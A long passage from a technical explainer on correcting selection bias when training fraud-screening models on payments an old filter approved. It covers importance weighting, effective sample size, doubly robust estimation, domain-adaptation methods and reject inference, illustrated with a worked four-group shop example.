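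Direct density-ratio estimation fits a formula r(x) for the ratio itself, without first estimating either of the two distributions. In the version by Sugiyama and colleagues, r maximises the average of log r(x) over the population sample while its average over approved cases stays at one. A least-squares version by Kanamori and colleagues (2009) minimises the squared gap between r(x) and the true ratio, averaged over approved cases. The true ratio is unknown, but multiplying out the square removes the difficulty:

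average over approved cases of r(x)² − 2 × average over the population of r(x) + a constant

Both averages require only features. This approach suits a builder who has two samples with mostly numerical features and no record of individual decisions. It produces a formula that the builder can tune on held-out cases and apply to new ones, whereas kernel mean matching in its basic form gives weights only for the cases it was run on. Kimura and Hino warn that estimates of the ratio become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart, as they are when the filter is strict.

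### Effective sample size

The weighted estimate of 960 frauds is right on average but imprecise. Group D contributes 600 of the 960, based on 100 payments. With a true fraud rate of 30%, the number of frauds among 100 payments has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.6. Each of these payments counts twenty times, so the standard error of D's contribution is about 92 frauds. The other three groups raise the standard error of the total only to about 95.

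Effective sample size is the usual summary of how much precision the weights cost. For weights w it is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

With equal weights this is the number of cases, and the more unequal the weights, the smaller it gets. For the 89,100 payments the graded filter approved, it is

100,000² / (80,000 × 1² + 5,000 × 2² + 4,000 × 2² + 100 × 20²) = 100,000² / 156,000 ≈ 64,100

or 72% of the actual number. The weighted payments estimate an average about as well as 64,100 randomly drawn payments would, provided that the quantity varies about equally in all groups.

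Fraud is concentrated in D, where the weights are largest. A random sample of about 10,500 payments with known outcomes would estimate the total number of frauds with the same standard error of 95. The figure of 64,100 is therefore far too high for the question the shop cares about most, and the builder should also check how many approved cases are behind each large weight.

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, express effective sample size as a share of the actual number of cases and work out what it approaches in large samples. For a screening filter their result becomes

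1 / [P(approved) × average over the population of 1 / P(approved | x)]

In this average, each group counts in proportion to its share of the population divided by its approval probability. D makes up 2% of payments, so it contributes 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4 to a total of 1.56. If the filter had approved 10 payments in D instead of 100, D would contribute 4, the effective sample size would fall to about 19,400, and the standard error of the estimated number of frauds in D would rise to 290.

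Cortes and colleagues (2010) derived a guarantee for training with weights, which Maia Polo and Vicente restate in terms of effective sample size. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are exactly right. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no model of the chosen type has a population loss that exceeds its weighted training loss by more than

2^(5/4) / √S × [(d log(2en/d) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8)

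Here n is the number of approved cases, S is the effective sample size as a share of n, e is the base of natural logarithms, and d is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible the model type is. Compared with equal weights, the bound is 18% higher when S is 72% and ten times as high when S is 1%. Because of the exponent 3/8, halving the bound takes more than six times as many cases.

This is an upper limit, so a model can do much better than the formula suggests. The formula is mainly useful for showing that the harm from large weights depends on their average square. If that average is infinite, the theorem gives no guarantee. Errors in estimated weights are an additional source of harm.

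### What the weights miss behind the other two filters

The shop can apply the same procedure to the records of the closed and informed filters. For the closed filter, the approved payments in A, B and C get weights of 1, 2 and 2, and the estimate is 80 + 200 + 80 = 360 frauds. For the informed filter, each of the three frauds in D gets a weight of 20, and the estimate is 420. Nothing in either calculation indicates a problem.

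| Old filter | Sum of weights | Estimated frauds (true number 960) | Effective sample size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Graded | 100,000 | 960 | 64,100 |
| Closed | 98,000 | 360 | 82,800 |
| Informed | 100,000 | 420 | 64,100 |

A high effective sample size shows that the weights are similar, but not that the approved cases cover the population. The closed filter gives the worst estimate yet has the highest effective sample size, because the payments that would have needed large weights are missing and the remaining weights are more equal.

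The sum of the weights reveals the closed filter because it is 2,000 less than the number of arrivals. But the builder will see this only if the shop counted its arrivals and nobody rescaled the weights. Rescaling is common. Cai and colleagues, for example, make the weights add up to the number of training cases, which is harmless for fitting a model but removes this clue. The informed filter can't be detected this way, because its weights are the same as the graded filter's.

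### Capping, flattening and leaving out features

A cap replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. If the shop caps its weights at 10 under the graded filter, D contributes 300 frauds instead of 600, and the total is 660. The standard error of D's share halves to 46 frauds, but the estimate is 300 too low on average, so the cap adds far more error than it removes.

The same cap does little harm in training. With D's payments weighted at 10, additive logistic regression gives D a risk of about 28%, compared with 29% at full weight and 22.5% with no weights. A count of frauds changes in proportion to the weight, but a fitted model's risk estimate for D changes little once D has enough weight to influence the fit. A builder can therefore cap the weights for training and use the full weights to estimate totals.

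Cai and colleagues cap the weights indirectly, by restricting the classifier's probabilities to between 0.05 and 0.95 before they calculate the odds. No weight can then exceed 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 before rescaling. They note that a builder could tune these limits. In the shop's data, 19 is exactly the correct weight for D if the target is the blocked payments. If D's approval rate were 1%, the correct weight would be 99, and the same limits would remove about four fifths of it.

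Flattening moves the weights towards 1 by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. With a power of one half, the weights 1, 2, 2 and 20 become 1, 1.4, 1.4 and 4.5, and the fitted risk in D is between 26% and 27%. A related method divides p(x) by a mixture of p(x) and p(x | approved) instead of p(x | approved) alone. If p(x) makes up a tenth of the mixture, no weight can exceed 10.

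The best exponent depends on how wrong the model is, how noisy the outcomes are and how accurately the builder knows the weights, which are all hard to determine. Instead of choosing one exponent, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit the model with several and average the results, using the data to decide how much each version counts. If the model is too simple, the average does as well in large samples as the best possible mixture of the versions. If the model is adequate, a suitable penalty moves the average towards the unweighted fit. Zhang and colleagues report that their method often did better than rules that select a single exponent. Their theory covers linear models of a numerical outcome fitted by least squares, so it would need extending to cover a logistic model of fraud.

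Basing the weights on fewer features can also make them less extreme. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature can never raise the large-sample effective sample size and may lower it. Suppose half of all payments arrive at night and the old filter approved these half as often as daytime payments, although the time of day doesn't help predict fraud once card and device are known. Including the time of day in the weights then reduces the effective sample size by a ninth without correcting any bias.

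Cai and colleagues follow this idea by training a decision tree on the cases with known outcomes, picking the features that mattered most in it, and estimating the weights from those. But a builder must judge each feature together with the others. In the tumour simulation by Dockès and colleagues, the dose of contrast agent mattered only once the image was known. If the filter used such a feature, leaving it out of the weights makes it hidden information.

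In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) condense the features with a neural network instead of selecting some of them. They train the network to keep what predicts the outcome, then estimate the density ratio on the condensed features and use it to fit a weighted predictor. This method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared on six synthetic and real data sets.

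The guarantee of faster improvement with more data holds only if the summary keeps everything relevant to the outcome. This is hard to achieve when the filter is strict, because the network learns what is relevant from approved cases and could easily lose a distinction that matters mainly among blocked payments.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with an outcome model, which predicts the risk from the features. Write m(x) for the predicted risk. The method adds up the predictions for all arrivals, including the blocked ones, and then corrects the total by the weighted errors on the approved cases:

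estimated frauds = Σ over all arrivals of m(x) + Σ over approved cases of (y − m(x)) / P(approved | x)

The estimate is right on average if either the outcome model or the approval probabilities are right. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero for every kind of case, so the weighted errors also average zero, even if the weights are wrong. If the approval probabilities are right, the weighted errors add up, on average, to the outcome model's total error over all arrivals, so adding them to the model's predictions cancels that error.

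In the shop, the unweighted logistic regression predicts about 832 frauds among all arrivals under the graded filter. Among the approved payments, it predicts about 7.5 too few frauds in each of A and D, and about 7.5 too many in each of B and C. Weighting these errors gives a correction of 7.5 − 15 − 15 + 150, or about 128, which brings the total to 960.

The combination also works when the approval model is wrong but the outcome model is right. With the faulty approval model that gave D a weight of 750, a flexible outcome model still leads to 960 frauds, because it fits every group exactly and leaves no errors for the weights to multiply. The combination also reduces the harm from capping the weights. With a cap of 10, the weights alone gave 660 frauds, but together with the logistic regression they give 885.

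Doubly robust estimation doesn't add information about D, though. Both features are already in the model, and nothing else in the records helps predict which payments in D are fraudulent, so the standard error of D's share is still about 92 frauds. In data with more features, a good outcome model would explain some of the variation in fraud within D and reduce the error.

The method still requires both conditions. Behind the closed filter, there are no prediction errors from D with which to correct the outcome model, so the estimated total depends on how that model extrapolates. It is about 700 frauds with the logistic regression and 400 with the decision tree that splits by device first. Behind the informed filter, a flexible outcome model predicts 3% for D, the approved payments match that rate, and the estimate is still 420. "Doubly" refers to two chances of modelling the recorded features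 correctly, neither of which corrects for a filter that acted on something unrecorded.

### Flexible models and neural networks

Weighting helps less when a model can already express the true risk for every kind of case, and it still makes the model less precise. Dockès and colleagues tested this on records from UK Biobank, a large health study. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict whether a person smoked, then tested them on 9,000 participants whose ages could differ from those in training. Weighting by age helped a linear model when the ages differed. It made gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, less accurate. Gradient boosting still did better than the linear model with or without a shift.

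Single decision trees may be an exception. Cai and colleagues point out that a tree chooses each split by looking at one feature at a time, so the mix of cases can influence the choice even if the filter used only recorded features. They report that weighted trees predicted better in simulations and on medical data. A builder with a flexible model should train it both with and without weights and compare the two.

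Importance weighting may have little lasting effect on neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs and weighted errors on one class up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the more heavily weighted class more often, but this effect largely disappeared after many passes through the data. By then, the predictions of networks trained with different class weights matched about as often as those of networks that differed only in their random starting values. A language model trained to recognise paraphrases showed the same pattern.

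This happens because a large network can fit every training case. A simple model has to accept errors somewhere, and the weights determine where, but when no errors are left, there is nothing to trade off. If a linear classifier trained with the usual logistic loss can separate the two classes perfectly, it ends up with the boundary farthest from the nearest cases on either side. Giving a case a weight of 20 is like entering it twenty times, and extra copies do not move this boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave the observation a theoretical basis.

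*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved a broader result, which covers linear models with more parameters than cases, very wide neural networks, and methods that change the weights during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. The proof is short for linear models that predict a number. Each training step adds a linear combination of the training cases' features to the parameters. If no case's features are a linear combination of the others', only one set of parameters reachable this way fits every outcome exactly, and weighted and unweighted training both end at it.

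Regularisation is one of two established ways to preserve the effect of the weights. It penalises large parameters and so prevents a perfect fit. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which acts on the squares of the parameters, restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They saw it as a drawback that the strength of the correction then depends on a penalty unrelated to the filter. Zhai and colleagues showed that the penalty must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, or the result stays close to that of unweighted training.

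The other is early stopping, which ends training before the network fits all the training data. The proofs of Zhai and colleagues do not apply to early stopping, but their paper cites comparisons on real data in which reweighting methods brought no significant improvement even with it.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attributed the weights' loss of influence to the logistic loss, which falls off exponentially once a case is on the correct side of the boundary. When they used a loss that falls off more slowly, the weights again influenced the final boundary, and test accuracy in their experiments rose by as much as 9% over the weighted standard loss. Their theory for linear models supported making the weights larger than the usual ratio, which is the opposite of flattening them.

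These experiments weighted whole classes or subgroups, not individual cases by their chance of approval, so they are only indirect evidence about a payment filter. How far the problem extends to screening depends on the data. It cannot arise with the shop's two features, because D contains fraudulent and honest payments with identical features, and no network can fit both. With hundreds of features, almost every payment is unique, and a large network could memorise all the outcomes. It would then give most training payments a risk near 0% or 100%, which makes it unsuitable for a threshold of 20%. A builder who needs usable probabilities therefore has to regularise or stop training early whether or not the cases are weighted, and doing so preserves some of the effect of any weights.

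Recent work has not settled the matter. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment and again saw the effect fade, after about 230 passes through the data. Vo also tried a covariate shift, in which networks had to tell animals from vehicles while the proportions of cats to dogs and of cars to trucks changed. Accuracy was about 50% with and without weighting, no better than guessing, so the test gives little evidence about whether weights help. The results of Jiao and colleagues are more encouraging, since their method uses neural networks and benefited from weighting. The builder of a screening model can check for an effect by training the network with and without weights and comparing its predictions for the kinds of case the old filter rarely approved. If the predictions don't differ, the weights have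 had no effect, even if they were estimated accurately.

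## Domain adaptation with the features of blocked cases

Domain adaptation fits a model to a target population for which the builder has features but few or no outcomes. Reweighting is one form of it, and uses the features of blocked cases only to decide how much each approved case should count. Other forms use those features to change how the model represents every case. For the shop, the approved payments are called the source, and all 100,000 screened payments are the target. The shop has outcomes for the source and features for the whole target.

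The usual approach is to convert each payment's features into a new set of numbers, called a representation, in which approved payments and all incoming payments have similar distributions. The builder then trains the model on the representations of the approved payments, hoping that this similarity will let it work on all incoming payments too.

### Matching feature statistics

The simplest methods make certain statistics of the two populations agree. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, does this for the spread of each feature and the correlations between features:

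1. Compute the covariance matrix (the table of variances and covariances) of the features among approved cases, and another among all arrivals.
2. Subtract the approved cases' average from each approved case, and multiply by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. The features now have equal spread and no correlation.
3. Multiply by the square root of the arrivals' covariance matrix and add the arrivals' average. The approved cases now have the arrivals' averages, spreads and correlations.
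4. Train a model on the transformed approved cases and apply it to new cases as they are.

CORAL gives bad results with the closed filter, which approved nothing in group D. The card feature is 1 for a foreign card and 0 for a home card, and the device feature is 1 for a new device and 0 for a known one. The filter also approved only half of B and C, so foreign cards and new devices are rarer among approved payments than among arrivals, and both features have about half the variance. CORAL treats this as a difference of scale and stretches the approved payments' features to match. A foreign card then has a larger value in the training data than in a new payment, so the model underestimates the new payment's risk.

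| Group | True fraud rate | Additive logistic regression | The same after CORAL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 2% | 2% | 0.7% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| D | 30% | 17% | 2.8% |

After CORAL, the estimates are too low everywhere, and D falls far below the shop's blocking threshold of 20%.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares more than spreads and correlations. It is the distance that kernel mean matching minimises, taken here between representations. Write z for the representation of a case and φ(z) for the values at z of a very large family of functions. Then

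MMD = ‖ average over approved cases of φ(z) − average over arrivals of φ(z) ‖

Instead of choosing weights, the builder now trains a neural network to produce z, minimising

average loss on approved cases + α × MMD²

where α sets how strongly to penalise differences between the populations. The first term needs outcomes, but only for approved cases, and the second needs only features.

### Adversarial training

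Adversarial training replaces the fixed distance with a second network that learns to tell the two populations apart. The standard version comes from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, and has three parts. A feature extractor turns each case into a representation, a label predictor estimates the outcome from it, and a domain classifier estimates whether the case came from the source or the target. For the shop, one round of training would go like this:

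1. Take some approved payments with their outcomes and some payments from the full stream without outcomes.
2. Run both sets through the feature extractor.
3. Compute the label predictor's loss on the approved payments.
4. Compute the domain classifier's loss on both sets.
5. Adjust the label predictor and the domain classifier so that each reduces its own loss.
6. Adjust the feature extractor so that the label predictor's loss falls and the domain classifier's loss rises.

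The feature extractor therefore minimises

outcome loss on approved cases − α × (origin loss on approved cases + origin loss on arrivals)

while the domain classifier maximises the same expression by reducing its own loss. If training succeeds, the representation predicts fraud among approved payments but reveals little about whether a payment came from the approved set.

Only step 6 differs from ordinary training. Ganin and colleagues handle it with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the representation on unchanged. When backpropagation computes how each parameter should change, the layer reverses the sign of the gradient going from the domain classifier to the feature extractor. Standard neural network software can then make all the updates together.

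They illustrate the method with points in two interlocking crescents, one for each outcome. The target data set is the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees, with the outcomes removed. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the adversarial one classified all points in both sets correctly. Rotation moves the points but leaves each crescent with the same outcome, so matching the shapes also matches the outcomes. A filter removes cases instead of moving them, so matching the features may not match the outcomes.

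### The Ben-David bound and its unobserved term

The theoretical case for alignment rests on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, restate it for a model h that sorts cases into two classes:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d(S, T) + λ

Here R_S(h) and R_T(h) are the shares of source and target cases that h gets wrong. Two models of the chosen type may disagree at different rates on source and target cases, and d(S, T) is the largest possible gap between these two rates for any such pair. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of this type can reach.

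The builder can observe the source error and can estimate the difference term from features. Ganin and colleagues describe a practical substitute for the difference term. The builder trains a classifier to separate equal numbers of source and target cases, measures its error ε on new cases, and computes the distance 2(1 − 2ε). This distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. For the closed filter, the best classifier for separating approved payments from all arrivals is wrong 45% of the time, which gives a distance of only 0.2. The populations look close, although the 2% of arrivals in D account for 600 of the 960 frauds. The distance would be 1.8 if the target were blocked payments alone, so the builder has to use the population that the new model will judge.

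Computing λ requires outcomes from the target. Suppose a model can block or release each of the shop's four groups separately. If no payment in D were fraudulent, releasing everything would be best, and λ would be 0.25% + 0.36% ≈ 0.6%. If every payment in D were fraudulent, a model that blocked only D would reach the same 0.6%. Now suppose the representation gives D the same value as A, so no model can treat them differently. λ stays at 0.6% if D has no fraud, but rises to 2.6% if D is all fraud, because blocking D would also block A and the best model therefore releases both. The closed filter's records are identical in both cases, so the builder cannot tell from them whether merging A and D was harmless.

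Johansson and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Moving from the original features to a representation can never increase the difference term or reduce λ. An alignment method can therefore shrink the difference term, which the builder sees, while λ grows unseen.

The bound is of little practical use to the shop even before any alignment. For a model that releases every payment, the three terms are 0.25%, 9.9% and 1.2%, so the bound allows a target error of up to 11.3%, while the actual error is 0.96%. The bound also weights a missed fraud and a blocked honest payment equally, whereas a blocking threshold of 20% implies that a missed fraud costs four times as much.

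### How alignment erases signs of fraud

An old filter blocks payments based on features associated with fraud, so the features that best separate approved payments from incoming payments are often the ones the new model needs most. Alignment penalises the model for keeping these features.

Under the closed filter, if a representation maps D onto the approved groups, a model using it must give D a score between 0.1% and 2%, the lowest and highest fraud rates in those groups. The actual fraud rate in D is 30%. The table compares several ways of merging groups. The gap is the largest difference, over all sets of the resulting groups, between a set's share of approved payments and its share of arrivals.

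| Representation | Gap between populations | Increase in training loss | Fraud risk assigned to D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four separate groups | 9.9 points | none | depends on extrapolation |
| D merged with A | 7.9 points | none | 0.1% |
| D merged with C | 9.9 points | none | 1% |
| D merged with B | 9.9 points | none | 2% |
| All groups merged | 0 | 14% | 0.25% |

Merging D with A narrows the gap because A is the only group over-represented among approved payments, making up 90% of them but 80% of arrivals. The penalty in adversarial training also falls most when D joins A. D has no approved payments, so the merger does not affect the logistic training loss, and even a weak penalty favours treating the most dangerous payments like the safest ones.

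The gap disappears completely only if the representation makes all payments identical. A strong penalty could cause this, because fraud is so rare among approved payments that losing all information about it raises the training loss by only 14%. A network with many continuous features has more ways to align the populations than merging whole groups, but the incentive is the same.

The graded filter gives some protection, because its 100 approved payments in D include 30 frauds. Merging D with A would raise the training loss by about a tenth, so a strong alignment penalty could cause the merge but a weak one would not. Yet under the graded filter a flexible model already learns the right risk for D without alignment, so the builder has little to gain from it. The informed filter approves the same mix of features as the graded one, so the domain classifier has the same task under both, and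 alignment cannot reveal the telephone calls.

Merging groups also undermines the covariate shift assumption, which made adaptation look possible. The closed filter causes only covariate shift in the original features. But if D and B share one value of the representation, the fraud rate at that value is 2% among approved payments and 6.7% (800 in 12,000) among arrivals. Johansson and colleagues make the general point that when a representation discards information, covariate shift can hold for the original features but not for the representation.

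### Perfect alignment with large errors

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment makes an easy problem impossible. Source cases are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are bad. Target cases are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are bad. A model that flags everything between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either population.

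Adding 1 to every source case and subtracting 1 from every target case leaves both populations spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they align perfectly. But the bad cases occupy the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. At every point, a model must be wrong in exactly one of the populations, so its two error rates always add up to 100%, and a model with no source errors is wrong about every target case.

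Johansson and colleagues construct an example in which the training objective cannot distinguish a good representation from a bad one. Each case has two features, and the outcome is bad exactly when the second is positive. The two features always have opposite signs in the source, so either one predicts the outcome perfectly there, but they always have the same sign in the target. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both populations. A representation that keeps only the second feature makes no errors on the target, and one that keeps only the first gets every target case wrong, yet both have zero source error and perfect alignment. The target lies entirely in a closed region, so more source data would not help choose between the two representations.

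A further result by Zhao and colleagues concerns populations with different rates of bad outcomes, which is what a working filter produces. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far apart two distributions are. Write d_Y for this distance between the source and target outcomes and d_Z for the distance between their representations. If d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, then

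source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Aligning the features more closely reduces d_Z, which raises the minimum total error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore concludes that methods that align features and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed" when outcome rates differ.

The inequality is weaker for rare outcomes than that verdict suggests. With fraud rates of 0.25% among the closed filter's approved payments and 0.96% among arrivals, perfect alignment implies a total error of at least 0.08%. Releasing every payment gives a total error of 1.2%, well above this minimum. The inequality therefore does not show that alignment harms the shop's model. The mergers in the table above are stronger evidence of harm.

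Zhao and colleagues also trained adversarial networks to read digits from one collection of images (the source) and tested them on another (the target) with a different mix of digits. Accuracy on the target rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. A shop that checked such a network only on approved payments would not see that it should have stopped training earlier. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes determining when outcome rates can be aligned without outcomes from the target as an open problem.

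In a related experiment, Johansson and colleagues removed more and more digits from the target while keeping all of them in the source. When source and target used the same kind of image, adversarial training did steadily worse as their mixes of digits diverged, although the source covered every target case. A filter instead removes cases from the source that remain in the target, so the experiment is direct evidence about differing outcome rates but not about closed regions.

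### Conditions under which alignment helps

Alignment works when the differences it removes do not help predict the outcome. In a standard test discussed by Johansson and colleagues, a network trained on plain images of digits must read digits printed over colour photographs. Earlier researchers reached more than 55% accuracy by training on the plain images alone, and more than 80% by also using unlabelled target images. Training with target labels gave more than 95%. The photographs clearly separate the two populations but do not help identify the digit, so a network can safely discard them.

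A payment filter could create a similar situation. Suppose the shop used to block every payment between midnight and 6 a.m. because no staff were on duty, and the time of day has nothing to do with fraud. Night payments then form a closed region, so reweighting cannot represent them. A representation that drops the time of day correctly gives night payments the same scores as comparable daytime payments. However, the approved records contain no night payments, so the builder has to assume, from outside the data, that the time of day is irrelevant. A builder who is confident of this can also delete the feature.

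Alignment needs a representation that has the same distribution in both populations and still gives the right risk for every case. Johansson and colleagues show that the existence of such a representation is necessary but not sufficient. In their example with two features, one feature is such a representation, but the method may choose the other. Existence is sufficient if the information the representation discards is equally important for predicting outcomes in both populations. This condition is unlikely to hold when the discarded information marks the cases the filter blocked.

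They also argue that the source and target distributions need not be equal, as long as the source covers the target. In the shop, the gap between approved payments and arrivals is 9.8 points under the graded filter and 9.9 under the closed one, so it hardly distinguishes a population with overlap from one without. Their alternative measure counts only target cases in regions where the source has almost no data. It is zero under the graded filter and 2% under the closed one.

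Their own bound on target error uses that measure and has three parts:

- the source error, reweighted wherever the source has enough cases;
- the share of the target that lacks coverage, multiplied by the largest possible loss;
- the harm from information that the representation discards.

The original four groups discard no information. A model that releases everything behind the closed filter therefore has a reweighted error of 0.36% in A, B and C, plus 2% for D, so its target error is at most 2.36%. This limit is much closer to the true 0.96% than the 11.3% from the Ben-David bound. It allows for every payment in D being a mistake, because the records don't support a tighter limit. If the representation discards information, the third part again depends on target outcomes that the builder does not have.

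Their results suggest some safer designs. A builder can penalise differences only where approved cases are scarce, or require the network to reconstruct the original features from the representation, which limits how much information it can discard. Without the reversed gradient, a domain classifier can also identify incoming payments unlike any approved payment, so that the shop can send them to the old rule or a reviewer instead of relying on the new model's score.

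### Transfer experiments with card payments

The largest test on card fraud involves transfer from one country to another. In *Transfer Learning Strategies for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Lebichot, Verhelst and colleagues (2021) used about 143 million online transactions from a source country, with a fraud rate of 0.13%, and about 60 million from a target country, with a rate of 0.21%. Each transaction had 23 features. They compared 15 methods over 82 test days, varying the share of target training outcomes available from 100% to 0.01%. They mainly measured how many of the 100 cards with the highest alerts each day were compromised.

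The source country's neural network, used unchanged and without rescaling the features, performed worst. When target outcomes were scarce, a naive Bayes classifier trained only on the source performed best. This simple model estimates the distribution of each feature separately among fraudulent and honest payments. With more target outcomes, methods trained on both countries did better. Lebichot and colleagues recommend averaging the naive Bayes score with that of a model trained on both countries. The average performed well at every number of target outcomes tested.

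They included a version of adversarial training that, unlike the original, also used the available target outcomes. They did not recommend it, and it compared less well on a measure covering all alert thresholds than on the top 100 cards. They tuned its penalty on ten days of validation data. The shop has no equivalent data, because its validation outcomes, like its training outcomes, come only from approved payments. It therefore cannot measure how a penalty affects the model's performance on blocked payments.

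*Transfer Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Siblini, Coter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the same collaboration brought this work into production. It covers transfer from online payments to physical payment terminals as well as between countries. Combining a source-only model with a model trained on both populations improved detection by around 15% over the source model without adaptation. The two papers share researchers and an industrial partner, so neither independently confirms the other.

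The shift in these experiments is between kinds of payment, not between approved and blocked payments. Customers and fraudsters behave differently in another country or at a terminal, but no filter has removed the outcomes of the target's most suspicious payments. *Adapted tree boosting for Transfer Learning* (2020) used nearly 5 million successful card transactions from five countries. Such data would not include payments that a fraud check had stopped, so the paper's results concern transfer among payments that went through.

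Lebichot and colleagues treated target payments without a known outcome as honest. This was reasonable for the move between countries, where only about one in 500 payments was fraudulent. It could do harm behind a filter, because about one in 15 of the payments that the graded filter blocked is fraudulent.

They also found that rescaling each feature separately was important for good results with most methods. One version replaces a value with its rank within its own country, which removes harmless differences such as a generally higher price level. But if the old filter approved only payments up to 500 euros and incoming payments go up to 5,000, ranking the two groups separately would give the largest payment in each group the same value. The model could then no longer detect that the 5,000-euro payment was outside the range of its training data.

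A builder who still wants to try alignment can train the model with and without it and compare the scores for blocked cases. If alignment mainly lowers the scores of the cases the old filter rated most dangerous, it has probably removed signs of fraud. The approved records cannot confirm this, but the comparison shows which blocked cases' scores depend most on the choice of method. Those cases would be the most informative to release.

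## Estimating the outcomes of blocked cases

Reject inference estimates the outcomes of blocked cases, whereas domain adaptation uses only their features. A lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejected ones, assigns each a presumed outcome based on the score, and retrains on both groups. The new training set covers the whole screened population, but the labels for rejected applicants are guesses. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues note in *Reject inference methods in credit scoring* (2021) that most of these methods are empirical.

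### Rules for labelling blocked cases

The shop's closed filter approved a random half of the payments in groups B and C and none in D, so it blocked 5,000 payments in B, 4,000 in C and all 2,000 in D. The additive logistic regression trained on the approved payments estimates a risk of 2% for B, 1% for C and 17% for D.

The crudest rule labels every blocked payment as fraud. Cut-off labelling, which credit scorers call hard cutoff augmentation, labels a blocked payment as fraud if its score exceeds a chosen limit and as honest otherwise. Parcelling sorts the blocked payments into score bands and labels a share of each band as fraud. The analyst usually sets this share by multiplying the predicted fraud rate by a factor greater than one, because blocked payments are probably riskier than approved ones with the same score.

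The table shows the fraud rates that a flexible model would learn from the approved and labelled payments together. Group A's rate stays at 0.1% throughout.

| Labelling rule | B | C | D | Groups blocked at a 20% threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| True outcomes | 2% | 1% | 30% | D |
| All blocked payments are fraud | 51% | 50.5% | 100% | B, C and D |
| Cut-off at a score of 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0% | none |
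| Cut-off at a score of 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 100% | D |
| Parcelling with a factor of 1.5 | 2.5% | 1.25% | 26% | D |
| Predicted probabilities, unchanged | 2% | 1% | 17% | none |

Labelling every blocked payment as fraud makes the new model stricter than the old filter. It would block 19,120 honest payments instead of 10,260, because it also blocks the half of B and C that the old filter approved. With cut-off labelling, the estimate for D rises from 0% to 100% when the analyst lowers the limit from 20% to 10%, and the recorded outcomes don't show which limit is better.

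Parcelling comes close to the true rate in D only because it multiplies the model's prediction of 17% by 1.5, which gives about 26%. Any factor above about 1.17 gets D blocked, and a factor of 1.76 would match the true rate. The same factor of 1.5 makes the estimates for B and C worse, because the filter chose at random there and the blocked payments are no riskier than the approved ones. Under the informed filter, the approved payments in D have a fraud rate of 3% and the blocked ones 31%, so the right factor would be more than 10. To choose the right factor, the analyst would already have to know roughly how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent.

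*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) nevertheless lists parcelling among the most popular strategies for reject inference, though it calls the practical benefit of reject inference questionable. *Driving Financial Inclusion Through Advanced Scoring with Alternative Data* (2025) is more favourable, describing a version that uses several dimensions as crucial to a scoring model for subprime borrowers.

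### What self-training can add

In self-training, a model labels the unlabelled cases itself and then learns from those labels, often over several rounds. If it uses its own probabilities as labels, nothing changes. Suppose the shop enters each blocked payment twice, once as fraud with weight m(x), the predicted risk, and once as honest with weight 1 − m(x). Credit scorers call this fuzzy augmentation. The coefficients of a logistic regression fitted to approved payments satisfy

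Σ over approved cases of (y − m(x)) × x = 0

for every feature in x, including a constant. The blocked payments add the term

Σ over blocked cases of (m(x) − m(x)) × x = 0

so the old coefficients still satisfy the equation for the enlarged data. The logistic loss has no other low points, so the refitted model is the same as before. In D, the shop would enter about 342 presumed frauds among 2,000 payments and get back a risk of 17%.

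The argument also applies to models other than logistic regression. For any label between 0 and 1, the logarithmic loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label. A model that had the lowest possible loss on approved cases therefore also has the lowest possible loss on the blocked cases that it labelled. The only effect of refitting is that standard software will report standard errors that are too small, because the data now appear to contain about 700 frauds instead of 220, although the shop has observed nothing new.

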